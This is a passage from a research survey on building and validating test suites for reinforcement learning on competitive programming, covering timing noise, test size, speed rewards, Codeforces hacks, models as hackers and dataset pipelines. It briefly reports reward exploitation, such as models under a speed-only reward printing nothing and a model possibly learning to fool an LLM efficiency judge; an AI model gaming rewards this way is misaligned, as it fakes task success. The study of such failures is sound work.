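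A setter may also have chosen the time limit with C++ in mind, while the model writes Python. The model then gets no reward for the right algorithm, and may learn to use whatever runs fast in Python instead of the intended method. He and colleagues avoided this mismatch by having their model write C++ in the reinforcement learning experiments.

Running programs in parallel adds noise to their measured times. Pipelines usually measure wall-clock time, the total elapsed time, which includes any wait for a free processor. If 64 programs share 16 processor cores, each gets about a quarter of a core, and a program that needs 0.8 seconds takes about 3.2. Processor time excludes this wait, but it is still noisy because programs on neighboring cores compete for memory. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this noise by running one program on one test at a time on two reserved cores, and they had 8,500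 such two-core units.

Chambon and colleagues measured this noise by rerunning unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training, and ranking each program's speed against a fixed list of human solutions. On average, a program's rank moved by 41.2 percentage points, enough to place a middling program among the fastest or slowest. They tried to correct the timings with a formula fitted to 36,660 pairs of measurements, but its predictions were worse than guessing the average. Moving the programs to a separate cluster solved most of the problem. Speeds on the cluster still drifted over time, and after they corrected for this, the rank correlation between old and new timings of the same programs rose from 0.54 to 0.96.

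Timing noise on this scale does little harm if the tests take 0.1 seconds and the limit is 2 seconds, but it matters when a dataset has large tests or when solutions are rewarded for speed.

### What a timeout can hide

A program stopped at the time limit might have failed in another way if it had kept running. For example, a program that stores a number for every pair of 100,000 vertices needs 40 gigabytes, so it would run out of memory on any machine of ordinary size. Because filling that table may take several seconds, the program can reach the time limit first and get the verdict "time limit exceeded".

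Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, checked how often this happens. (This team, like Chambon's, is at Meta, and did not build ScaleBox.) They trained a model with 32 billion parameters in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and working as an agent in a terminal. They collected the programs that exceeded a limit on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, and ran them again with 100 times as much time. For the models trained on complete test suites, the results were:

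| Result with 100 times the time | Reasoning alone (104 programs) | Python tool (89 programs) | Terminal agent (69 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 34.6% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| Wrong answer | 2.9% | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| Out of memory | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Still too slow | 49.0% | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| Other | 4.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Across the 18 models in the study, 5% to 14% of these programs ran out of memory, and 16% to 40% were correct but too slow. Many were still running when the longer limit expired, which suggests that their algorithms were far too inefficient, or at least that faster hardware would not have let them finish in time.

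For the programs that never finished properly, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the code several times and vote on whether the method was sound, and people reviewed the cases where the votes differed. The team attributed between 5% and 32% of the original failures to bugs, depending on the model. The upper end of that range depends on Claude's reading of the unfinished programs.

Mistaking another kind of failure for slowness doesn't affect training with an all-or-nothing reward, because programs that are slow, wrong or out of memory all get zero reward. It matters when the model gets feedback on why its program failed, since "too slow" can be misleading feedback for a program with a bug. It also matters to researchers who use timeouts to count how many programs needed a better algorithm.

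### Training with small tests and large ones

Zheng and colleagues' main experiment tested what the size of the inputs does to the model. They trained separate copies of the same model on the smallest release of CodeContests+, changing only which tests counted toward the reward:

$$R_k(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if program } y \text{ passes every test with input shorter than } 10^k \text{ characters} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

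They used values of k from 2 to 6, and a final version in which every test counted. Each model then faced the same complete tests on LiveCodeBench. These are the failures of the reasoning-only model on hard problems, averaged over three training runs:

| Tests that counted in training | Exceeded time or memory | Wrong answer or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 1,000 characters | 17.3% | 37.5% |
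| All inputs | 8.7% | 49.0% |

Training with large tests halved the number of programs that were too slow, but the number of wrong programs rose by more than the number of slow ones fell, so the model did not solve more hard problems. The same trade-off appeared in all three settings. In a problem-by-problem comparison, 43.7% of the time-limit and memory-limit failures of the model trained with the smallest tests became wrong answers or crashes in the model trained with all the tests. This is probably because a model trained with large tests stops submitting correct brute-force solutions, which would fail anyway, and attempts faster algorithms that it can't yet write correctly.

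The trade-off appeared only on problems near the limit of what a model could do. The 32-billion-parameter model showed it on hard problems, while a 7-billion-parameter model already showed it on medium ones.

The result also depends more on the size of the inputs than on their number. Another comparison used one model trained on the original CodeContests and another trained on CodeContests+. The original has more tests per problem, but few of them are large. Time and memory failures on hard problems were 28.9% with the original and 15.8% with CodeContests+.

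Zheng and colleagues then changed the speed of a model's programs without further training, by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. They subtracted the weights of a model trained on small tests from those of one trained on all tests, and added the difference to the second model. On 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict model and the new one solved, the new one's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average, and 1.30 times as fast where the strict model's program had taken more than a second. But the new model gave more wrong answers, as expected from the trade-off, and adding much more of the difference made it stop producing usable answers.

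### Rewarding speed

With an ordinary limit, a program that takes 1.9 seconds earns as much as one that takes 0.1. An obvious way to get faster programs is to pay more for them, and Chambon and colleagues tried many ways of doing so. They built DMC-Optim, a cleaned set of 2,723 CodeContests problems, and trained on 1,000 of the 1,302 whose tests separated fast solutions from slow ones. To score the models, they counted the share of programs that were correct, and then the share that were correct and also ranked among the fastest half, or the fastest 30%, of human solutions to the same problem. For a model with 7 billion parameters:

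| What earned the reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Passing the original and new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Passing, with more reward for a shorter average time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Passing with a 2-second limit on the large tests | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| Passing with a 0.5-second limit on the large tests | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
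| Passing and ranking in the fastest 30% of human solutions | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Points for passing plus points for speed | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Speed alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The result in the last row is expected, because a program that prints nothing runs very fast. Adding points for speed to points for correctness has the same fault to a lesser degree, since a wrong program can still earn points by being fast. Rewarding only correct programs, in proportion to their speed, fixes this, but it brought only small gains in speed and reduced correctness somewhat.

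All-or-nothing rewards with a demanding standard for speed gave the best results. A plain limit of half a second did nearly as well as comparing attempts with human solutions, and the comparison needs a large collection of timed submissions. Contest setters have always used plain limits, though looser ones. The half-second limit worked here because the large tests took long enough to measure and the timings were steady. When limits were set separately for each test from the times of the fastest human solutions, they were so tight that too few attempts earned any reward, and correctness fell by 17% to 27%.

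Rewards that sorted correct programs into a few speed classes worked better than rewards that rose smoothly with speed. Chambon and colleagues believe that the classes filter out some of the timing noise. Pass-or-fail rewards generally did better still, which they connect with DeepSeek's observation that such simple rewards help keep a model from exploiting them. The formula for the advantage can also amplify timing noise. If 16 programs are equally fast and one earns the reward only because of a lucky measurement, DeepSeek's formula, which divides by the standard deviation, gives that program an advantage of +3.87. If 8 of 16 programs are truly faster, each gets only +1. The team therefore left out the division, which makes the two advantages +0.94 and +0.5. It also discarded timings more than 30 training steps old, because the cluster's speed might have changed.

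The gains held for larger models. With the fastest-30% reward, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model kept its share of correct programs at about 70%, while the share that were also in the fastest half rose from 30.7% to 50.4%. Unlike the stricter tests in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, this reward improved speed without reducing correctness. The two experiments are hard to compare, however, because Chambon and colleagues measured correctness without a time limit, so they counted a right but slow program as correct, while Zheng and colleagues counted it as a failure.

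#### Rewards without a clock

*Nanbeige 4.1-3B*, a report on a small general-purpose model from the Chinese company Boss Zhipin, avoids timing altogether. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026) describes two stages of training on code. In the first, the reward is the share of tests passed. In the second, a program that passes every test can earn an extra reward for time:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} & \text{if any test fails} \\ R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correctness}} + R_{\text{time}} & \text{if every test passes.} \end{cases}$$

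A second language model, trained for this purpose, reads the program, estimates how its running time grows with input size, and compares this with the best known growth rate for the problem. In the tree example, it should give the time reward to the program that reuses the parent's distance but not to the one that walks to the root, even if the tests contain no chains.

This method is immune to noise and needs no large tests, but it depends on two judgments by language models. The reference growth rate comes from solutions that strong models wrote and another model merged into one, so it may not be the best possible. The estimate for each program can also be wrong, and a model in training might learn to write code that the judge mistakenly rates as efficient. During the second stage, the time reward rose substantially and the correctness reward rose a little. This shows that the model learned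 to get higher scores from the judge, but it doesn't show how much faster the model's programs became.

A third option is to time programs in a simulator. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite slow C++ contest programs. They timed the programs in gem5, which simulates a processor and reports how long a program would take on it, so the same program always gets the same time. Timings on real hardware can vary widely. Chambon and colleagues cite PIE, the collection these programs came from, for apparent speedups of 1.91 times between identical programs. However, simulating a program takes far longer than running it.

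In this experiment, the reward was 0 for a wrong rewrite and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the original program gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The faster rewrites would have needed an average speedup of about 36 for rewriting to match the average reward for copying. Two standard training methods taught the model to copy. After training, more than 98% of its programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original.

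Ramasubramanian and colleagues changed how the method credits high rewards. Each level of reward has one unit of credit, shared equally among the attempts that reach it. If four rewrites earn 0, 1, 1 and 4, the last three share the credit for the levels up to 1, and the fastest gets all the credit from 1 to 4. The weights are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 3.33, so the fast rewrite counts ten times as much as a copy, instead of four times. With this change, the average reward rose to 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. Fewer individual programs were correct, which is acceptable when a judge can test 1,024 attempts and keep the best, but not when the model gets only one.

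## Hacks and tests aimed at specific wrong solutions

A setter who adds a long chain or a maximum-size graph is guessing how programs will fail, while a hacker reads a particular program and then builds a valid input that breaks it. People have made about a million such attempts on Codeforces, and researchers now want language models to do the same for training data.

### How hacking works on Codeforces

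Codeforces allows hacks at three points, with different consequences:

| When | Who may hack | What a successful hack does |
|---|---|---|
| During an ordinary round | Contestants who have locked their own solution to the problem | Earns the hacker points, while a failed attempt costs points |
| In the open phase after an educational round, 24 hours when these rounds began in 2015 | Any visitor | Joins the official tests, and Codeforces retests every complete solution before the results become final |
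| For a week or so after almost any round ("uphacking") | Strong contestants, at first those in the top division | Joins the tests for future submissions |

When MikeMirzayanov announced the educational rounds, he warned that the jury's tests would probably be incomplete and invited people to copy other contestants' code and stress-test it. In 2024, users answering a question from lOthBroK286 said that uphacking required the rank of Candidate Master or higher.

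The hacker sends either an input or a generator that prints one. Codeforces checks the input with the problem's validator and does not run the target program if the input is invalid. Otherwise, the authors' solution computes the expected output, the target program runs, and the checker judges the result. Commenters on MikeMirzayanov's post introducing uphacking explain that the system treats the authors' solution as correct. If a hack breaks that solution, the attempt gets a "failure" verdict and a person has to investigate.

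The validator can be wrong too. In one Codeforces round, people hacked solutions to Problem F with queries where x was 0, although the statement ruled this out. According to a reply on I_am_Polish_Girl's blog, Codeforces cancelled those hacks, removed the tests and rejudged all submissions. djm03178 has proposed that setters treat wrong validators and checkers as seriously in the open phase as during the contest.

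### Inputs that break common methods

Tests can be aimed at a problem, a known shortcut or a single program. In the ordering problem, a graph with one vertex and no edges is aimed at the problem, because a setter can find it by reading the constraints. An edge from 2 to 1 is aimed at the shortcut of printing 1, 2, …, n, and a setter can add it without seeing anyone's code. A hack is aimed at one program, though it may also break others with the same mistake. The "hacking inputs" in HardTests are aimed at shortcuts, since the model makes up the flawed solutions.

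A hack against quicksort can target the rule a program uses to choose its pivot, the element it compares the others against. Quicksort splits the other elements into those smaller and larger than the pivot, then repeats this on each part. If a program always picks the first element, an already sorted list leaves one part empty every time. Sorting n = 200,000 different numbers then takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 20 billion, compared with fewer than 5 million for a typical random list. Picking the middle element avoids this on sorted lists, but a hacker who knows the rule can still put an extreme value at each position the program will pick. If the program picks its pivots at random, from a seed the hacker can't predict, no fixed list is reliably slow.

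Hash functions have a similar weakness. They turn a string into a number, so that a program can compare numbers instead of whole strings. A common choice is

$$h(a) = \left(\sum_j a_j\, q^j\right) \bmod p,$$

where a_j is the j-th letter as a number, starting from j = 0, and the programmer chooses q and p. Suppose a is 0, b is 1 and so on, with q = 31 and p = 101. The string "id" gives 8 + 3 × 31 = 101, which leaves remainder 0, and "aa" also gives 0. The program therefore treats the two strings as equal. With q = 37, "id" gives 18 and the same input does no harm.

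Real programs use a much larger p, but a hacker who can read q and p in the code can still find a collision. *CodeHacker* finds one with lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points. For smaller p, it generates random strings until two collide. With 4 billion possible hash values, about 75,000 strings give a 50% chance of a collision.

Hash tables in standard libraries are an easier target because thousands of programs share the same hash function, so one list of bad keys can slow them all. A commenter on Um_nik's blog complains that 90% of the hacks in open phases are of this general type, but that figure is an impression.

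Greedy rules fail where the setter's statement has an exception that the rule ignores. In a Codeforces problem that *CodeHacker* uses as a case study, a program must write N as the sum of four different positive integers, of which at least three are products of two different primes. The submission always prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. This works until N − 30 is itself 6, 10 or 14, so the program fails only for N = 36, 40 and 44. If N can be as large as 200,000, a random N has about a 0.0015% chance of being one of these, but a suite that tries every N up to 50 finds all three. (Printing 6, 10, 15 and N − 31 in those cases is correct.)

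Small tests don't always expose a wrong solution. *CodeHacker* describes another submission, for a problem where the task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to n so that the product of their factorials is a perfect square. The submission uses patterns based on the remainder when n is divided by 4. These hold for small n, but the attack broke the submission with n = 998,787.

Overflow often starts at an exact point. A program that adds the squares 1² + 2² + … + n² in 32-bit integers is correct up to n = 1,860, where the sum is 2,146,682,110. The next square takes the sum past the 32-bit limit, so the program gives a wrong answer for every larger n.

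### Historical hacks as data

*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects hacks that people made on Codeforces. The Codeforces API listed 1,002,339 attempts, of which 393,382 succeeded (39%, although the paper reports 42%). Most successful hacks forced a wrong answer, and the next largest group made the program exceed the time limit. In 15.4% of attempts, the input was illegal. Since people submit illegal inputs this often, hacks written by a model also need to be checked by a validator.

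The dataset is smaller and less varied than the total suggests. Hort and Moonen had to drop 104,765 successful hacks because the interface shortens long inputs. These probably included many hacks that made programs too slow. That left 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems, with more hacks for easier problems.

The larger loss is that most of the programs the hacks broke are missing. Codeforces doesn't let crawlers collect submissions, so Hort and Moonen searched for the hacked programs in a 2018 collection of 3.4 million programs. They found 2,196, fewer than one for every hundred hacks. The other hacks are still useful as extra tests for their problems, but without the broken programs they can't teach a model to find an input that breaks a given program.

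### Models as hackers

*Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two tasks on TCGBench, a benchmark of 208 problems. In the first, a model wrote a generator for a problem, with the sizes fixed at their maximum. The generator counted as valid if at least five accepted programs gave the same output on all ten of its inputs, without crashing or taking more than 10 seconds. In the second, the model also received a wrong program, which had passed at least 60% of the official tests, and had to write a generator whose input would make that program fail.

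These are the success rates on one attempt for the 129 problems that come from a Chinese school olympiad:

| | Valid generator | Generator that breaks a given program |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced contestants | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| o3-mini | 86.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 52.6% |
| Claude 4 | 88.0% | 37.8% |

The people lost 6 points between the tasks and Claude 4 lost 50. Problem difficulty does not explain Claude 4's drop, because Cao and colleagues kept only problems that an older model, o1-mini, could solve on its first try. The gap may be wider than the table shows. In the second task, they checked that a standard solution ran successfully and that the wrong program gave a different output or failed, but they ran no validator, so some illegal inputs may have counted as hacks.

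Finding the bug seems harder than writing the generator. For 66 of the wrong programs, people explained the mistake and wrote instructions for exposing it. Given these explanations and instructions, o3-mini broke 83.2% of the 66 programs on its first try.

Cao and colleagues also measured the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If c of n sampled generators succeed, they estimate it as

$$\text{success@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

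If 4 of 10 samples succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 52.6% with one attempt to 91.6% with ten, while DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 66.7% to 80.0%. R1 seems to find a given bug either on most attempts or on none. Since a pipeline can run every attempt and keep any that works, a model whose attempts vary more can be better for hacking.

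Rates were lower on other benchmarks. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), the best of 13 models, Qwen3-32B, exposed 43.8% of the incorrect programs. It exposed 52.2% of those that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that were too slow, and all the other models also did worse on slow programs.

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, chose much harder targets. They took wrong submissions from recent Codeforces rounds, preferring those that had passed all the setters' tests before someone hacked them. They then removed 58 that a random generator could break within a minute, and 21 that contained deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong output for one unlikely constant. They think contestants may plant these as bait, because successful hacks earn points. The uphacking rule forbids hacks of solutions with intentional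 mistakes, partly because each one would add a useless test.

o3-mini succeeded on 8.6% of the 324 remaining submissions, although its rating suggested that it could solve 48.7% of the problems. Giving it a correct solution raised the rate to only 9.3%. On the submissions that people had hacked, the two best models succeeded about 4% of the time. These results are compatible with the 63% in TCGBench because TCGBench didn't filter out programs that a large random input would break.

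Random search broke more submissions when it had a trusted program to compare against. DeepSeek-V3 broke 2.4% of the submissions by reasoning alone, 4.0% by writing a random generator and its own brute-force solution, and 15.1% when the search could use a known correct solution. Faulty brute-force programs caused most of the false alarms. Dataset builders can usually compare against accepted submissions instead.

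### CodeHacker's attack phase

*CodeHacker* has that advantage. Once it has repaired a problem's validator and checker, it attacks submissions that pass the local tests but that the official judge rejected. Its targets are therefore known to be wrong, and the model only has to show why. An input counts as a successful hack if it meets three conditions:

1. The refined validator accepts the input.
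2. The standard solution gets the verdict "accepted" on it.
3. The target submission gets any other verdict.

The model writes only the input, so it can't invent a wrong expected output. The second condition is weaker than it looks, though, because the standard solution produces the expected output. The condition can fail if the standard solution crashes, runs out of time or prints something that the checker can tell is invalid, but not if it prints a wrong number that looks valid. An illegal input that the validator misses can also meet the third condition by accident, through the masking effect.

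Before it writes a hack, the model can run the target on small inputs and use Python to calculate, for example, how many steps a loop takes in the worst case. It then chooses between a random stress test, an input designed for the suspected bug and, if the program uses hashing, a collision. If the attempt fails, it gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. The success rates were:

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
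|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 23.76% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 51.40% | not tested |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.37% | 20.06% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.65% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 10.00% |

Reasoning made much more difference than the agent's tools. With GPT-5 Mini, the rate fell from 51.40% to 46.60% without the feedback loop, 49.86% without the analysis step, 50.12% without stress tests and 51.00% without hash collisions. The collision generator broke every target that used a breakable string hash, but these were only about 0.4% of the targets. That share is far below the commenter's 90%, probably because the official tests had already rejected the target programs, while people in the open phase try to break programs that have passed so far.

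Adding the hacks to CodeContests+ changed the error rates as follows:

| | Correct programs accepted (TPR) | Wrong programs rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems, before | 96.02% | 85.72% |
| Ordinary problems, with hacks | 95.86% | 96.31% |
| Special-judge problems, before | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| Special-judge problems, with hacks | 96.38% | 96.05% |

About three quarters of the false acceptances disappeared in each group, more than the 65% that the best single model broke. This may be because a hack for one program also breaks others with the same bug, or because the final suite combines attacks by several models.

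The stricter tests also lowered the scores of models that write solutions, by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini moved ahead of Gemini 3.0 Flash, but they were only 0.2 points apart both before and after.

### Accepted programs that fail later

The hacks also made the suite reject slightly more programs that the official judge had accepted. *CodeHacker* interprets this as a correction of wrong official verdicts. Earlier findings make this plausible. Hort and Moonen cite a 2023 study by Kaibo Liu and colleagues, who ran random tests on 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 AtCoder problems and found at least one wrong solution for 43.1% of the problems. The overall share of wrong solutions could still be small, since there were nearly 600 solutions per problem on average.

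Codeforces' rules also leave known errors in the labels. After a successful uphack, a practice submission changes to "hacked", but a submission from the contest keeps its old verdict. One user resubmitted code accepted during a contest and got "wrong answer" because the test set had since grown. A dataset could thus contain the same program twice with opposite labels.

However, *CodeHacker* has not shown that this explains its own figures. Its team reviewed the repaired validators and checkers and had expert contestants inspect a random sample of 600 hacks. All 600 were legal and broke their targets, but the targets were submissions that the official judge had already rejected. The paper describes no check of the accepted submissions that the new tests reject, which are the ones in dispute.

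TPR fell only slightly, by 0.24 points on the 1,000 special-judge problems and 0.16 on the 1,000 ordinary ones. If every problem counts equally, four faulty hacks that each reject all the correct programs for one problem would explain the whole fall. A sample of 600 from several thousand hacks could easily miss all four. Before the attacks, CodeContests+ already rejected 3% to 4% of accepted programs, which accounts for most of the difference from a perfect TPR. Those rejections could come from hidden bugs, faulty tests or time limits.

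Several checks would tell a real bug from a faulty hack:

- Read the input against the statement, because the validator may share the model's misreading. The queries with x = 0 would fail this check.
- Shrink the hack until a brute-force solution can handle it, and compare the answer with the standard solution's. If they differ, the standard solution may be the program with the bug.
- Run other accepted programs on the hack, preferably ones that use different methods. If they disagree with the expected output but agree with each other, the hack is suspect.
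- Rerun any program that fails only by timing out, with a longer limit. *CodeHacker* copied Codeforces' compilers and settings, but the speed of the machine can still differ.
- For problems with several right answers, verify the rejected output by hand or with a second checker.

The third check can mislead, because a hack that many accepted programs fail may test a case that the official tests left out. A person then has to decide what the statement requires. Xie and colleagues did such checks on AtCoder and withdrew about a fifth of their accusations, so the correction that *CodeHacker* describes is plausible for most of the programs but unlikely to hold for all of them.

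### Overfitting to the wrong programs at hand

*CodeHacker* raised TNR to 96.05%, but the rate for unseen programs is probably lower. It selected wrong programs that the old tests had missed, wrote inputs to break them, and then reported how many wrong programs the new tests caught. The paper doesn't describe keeping any wrong programs out of the attack phase for the final measurement.

How well a hack works against other wrong submissions depends on how specific it is. The input N = 36 breaks any program that prints 6, 10, 14 and the remainder. The strings "id" and "aa" break only programs that use 31 and 101 as hash constants, so a model that picks other constants will pass. A better experiment would split the wrong submissions for each problem into two halves, write hacks against one half and measure TNR on the other. If TNR improves almost as much on the second half as on the first, the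 hacks are catching common mistakes.

*CodeContests-O* raises the same question to a lesser degree. It used known solutions to revise its generators, and it measured a TPR of 89.35% and a TNR of 90.30% on the entire pool of about 11 million solutions. That pool includes the solutions used for feedback, although they may be a small part of it.

A random split doesn't remove every distortion, because the same bugs appear in both halves. Suppose 100 people submit wrong programs for the ordering problem. Ninety print 1, 2, …, n, six crash on a graph without edges and four are too slow. A suite with only one small graph, which has an edge from 2 to 1, gets a TNR of 90%, although it catches only one of the three mistakes. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) criticizes large pools of wrong programs for this reason, since a suite gets credit for every copy of a common bug it catches.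 If each pattern of failures counted once, the suite in this example would score one in three.

The choice of attacker can also bias a test suite. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, a small model, on the 66 explained bugs. On a separate set of 79 textbook problems, its success rate with ten attempts rose from 56.7% to 91.7%. But it often reported integer overflow or reads past the end of an array in code that already guarded against them, so its hacks would tend to cover the same few mistakes.

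When a model writes both the programs and the tests, the tests can miss the same mistakes the programs make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) had models write tests directly, and model-written solutions passed them easily. On AtCoder problems with official tests, the solutions scored substantially better on the model's own tests than on the official ones. This is a reason, in training, to have a different model write the hacks than the one that is learning, and to target the learning model's latest wrong programs as well as old human ones.

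## Language-model pipelines that build all the parts, compared

In a dataset of ten thousand problems, each problem needs a test generator, expected outputs, a checker and some way to tell legal inputs from illegal ones. A language model that writes these parts gets some of them wrong. Pipelines find the mistakes by running the parts against each other or against known programs, as contest setters do, and return the failures to the model to fix. The pipelines differ mainly in what they run and which part the model may then change.

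### Error reports from a validator

Wang and colleagues built CodeContests+ in five steps:

1. The model reads the statement and writes a generator with about 20 commands.
2. A second agent, a model with different instructions, writes a validator and revises it if it rejects a sample input.
3. The pipeline runs the commands and gives every input to the validator.
4. If the validator rejects an input, the first agent receives the rule that the input broke and, where possible, the line. It revises the generator or the commands, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until every input passes.
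5. A known correct solution computes the expected outputs, and a third agent chooses or writes the checker.

Compilation errors and timeouts also go back to the first agent. To make these rarer, the team adapted testlib for use by language models.

This loop does not check how hard the tests are. Suppose the model writes the first version of `dag`, which draws every edge from a smaller number to a larger one. All its graphs are legal, so the model gets no report, and the finished suite accepts the program that prints 1, 2, …, n. Wang and colleagues ran human submissions only on finished suites, to measure the suites and filter out bad problems.

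HardTests simply discards the inputs that fail its validator, without prompting the model for a better generator. Instead, the original prompt for the generator includes the validator and a correct solution, which He and colleagues found made legal inputs more likely.

### Agreement between two correct solutions

*Klear-CodeTest*, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, has no validator. It uses only problems with at least two correct solutions that pass the existing tests. The model receives the statement and an accepted solution, and writes one generator for 80 "regular" inputs and another for 20 corner cases. Even for the regular inputs, the instructions ask for data that makes brute-force programs fail, such as chains and stars in tree problems.

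The pipeline then runs two correct solutions on every input, within the problem's time and memory limits. If their outputs agree, the input and output become a test. If the outputs differ, or either solution crashes or runs too long, the model receives the error and rewrites the generator. Two rounds of rewriting were enough for about 80% of problems. The team stopped after three rounds because the third helped few of the remaining problems.

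An illegal input gets through if both solutions react to it in the same way, as two queue-based programs do with a cyclic graph. The method can also attribute a failure to the wrong part. The paper lists as an advantage that disagreement exposes inputs with several right answers or rounding differences, but those inputs are legal and the fault lies in the comparison. If outputs for the ordering problem are compared only as text, two correct programs will disagree on most graphs and agree on a chain, which has one valid order. The model is then told that its generator is faulty, and the suite may end up with little except chains. Similarly, if one of the two solutions is a slow Python program, the largest legal graphs fail, which may lead the model to make smaller ones.

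In Klear-CodeTest, a model decides whether a problem needs a checker and, if so, writes one in Python. A second model call reviews and repairs it. The team tested this on 700 problems that needed a special judge, and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 tests. The first stage produced 334 valid checkers and the review raised this to 426, leaving 39% of the problems without a valid one. The paper doesn't specify whether the tests included incorrect outputs. If they didn't, a checker that accepted everything would also have counted as valid.

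### Failures of correct and incorrect submissions

*CodeContests-O* starts from the generators in CodeContests+ and has GPT-5 improve them:

1. The model reads the statement and the old generator, lists likely mistakes, edits the generator and writes new commands.
2. The pipeline runs the commands, and the reference solution computes the expected outputs.
3. It judges the problem's correct and incorrect submissions on these tests.
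4. The model receives a report of the commands that crashed, the tests on which the reference solution failed, the correct submissions that the suite rejected and the incorrect ones that it accepted.
5. The model replaces bad commands, adds new ones and edits the generator, and the pipeline returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the suite accepts at least 95% of the correct submissions and rejects at least 90% of the incorrect ones, or after three rounds. The model edits the generator by giving a code fragment and its replacement, and the pipeline skips any edit whose fragment doesn't match the code exactly. When an input is too long to show, the pipeline gives the model the command that produced it instead. The model writes and revises the checker in the same loop.

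This design can repair the weak `dag`. Contestants have probably submitted the program that prints 1, 2, …, n and officially received "wrong answer". That program passes every test in step 3 and appears in the report. The model can then identify that the program ignores the edges, and add a line to `dag` that shuffles the vertices.

The team scored each stage on about 11 million submissions:

| Suite | Correct programs accepted (TPR) | Wrong programs rejected (TNR) |
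|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+, smallest release | 85.68% | 86.03% |
| CodeContests-O before any feedback | 86.04% | 89.42% |
| After one round | 89.20% | 89.62% |
| After two rounds | 89.35% | 90.30% |
| After three rounds | 89.37% | 90.89% |

Almost all the improvement in TPR came in the first round, which suggests that the report quickly exposes tests that correct programs fail. TNR rose by 3.4 points when GPT-5 revised the old generators without feedback, and by only 1.5 points over the next three rounds. Since the average TPR stayed below the 95% target, many problems must have used all their rounds without reaching it.

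### Which faults each design can find

The three kinds of feedback find different faults. For the ordering problem:

| Fault in the suite | Validator's reports | Two correct solutions | Many submissions with verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graph has a cycle | Found if the validator checks for cycles | Found if the two programs react differently | Found if some correct programs fail |
| Every edge runs from a smaller number to a larger one | Missed | Missed | Found if a wrong program in the pool ignores the edges |
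| The checker accepts only the stored order | Missed | Found if the two programs print different orders | Found, because correct programs fail |
| The reference solution has a bug | Missed | Found unless both programs have the bug | Found if correct programs disagree with it |

The approach in the last column looks best, but it needs a large pool of submissions, which new and unpopular problems lack. It also relies on the official verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. A rejected program doesn't show which rule the input broke, whereas a validator can report the line. *CodeContests-O* calls its first stage a generator-validator design, but the steps it describes include no separate validator run. Combining the approaches in the first and last columns would cover more of the faults, and *PaCoRe* does roughly this to prepare its training data. Its team generates and validates inputs as in CodeContests+,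 then checks the tests against correct and incorrect submissions, which gave about 5,000 Codeforces problems. If a problem needs a special judge, a model writes one or the team skips the problem.

A model solving a new problem has no submissions to learn from. In *Solvita*, Li and colleagues partly guard against a weak generator by running it many times with different seeds and expecting several distinct legal inputs. That would catch a generator that prints one fixed graph, but not the weak `dag`.

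### Problems lost and costs

| Dataset | Problems at the start | Problems kept | Share lost | Tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 13,610 | 11,690 | 14.1% | 25 to 98 |
| CodeContests-O | 13,610 | 11,682 | 14.2% | 40 |
| Klear-CodeTest | 28,315 | 27,965 | 1.2% | 86 |
| HardTests | – | 26,600 | At least 32% | About 39 |

These losses have little to do with how well the pipelines write tests. Wang and colleagues dropped their 1,920 problems before generating anything, because the problems were interactive, needed pictures, lacked a correct submission, read from files or had broken statements. Klear-CodeTest's count starts after the team removed problems without two working solutions. The 32% for HardTests is the share of collected problems that had no correct program. Klear-CodeTest's comparison lists HardTests with 47,136 problems, apparently from an earlier release.

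He and colleagues paid an average of $0.23 per problem for GPT-4o calls to generate the inputs and any special judging function. The total for 26,600 problems is about $6,100, which is very small for a training dataset by 2026 standards. They report that recent open-weight models also work well.

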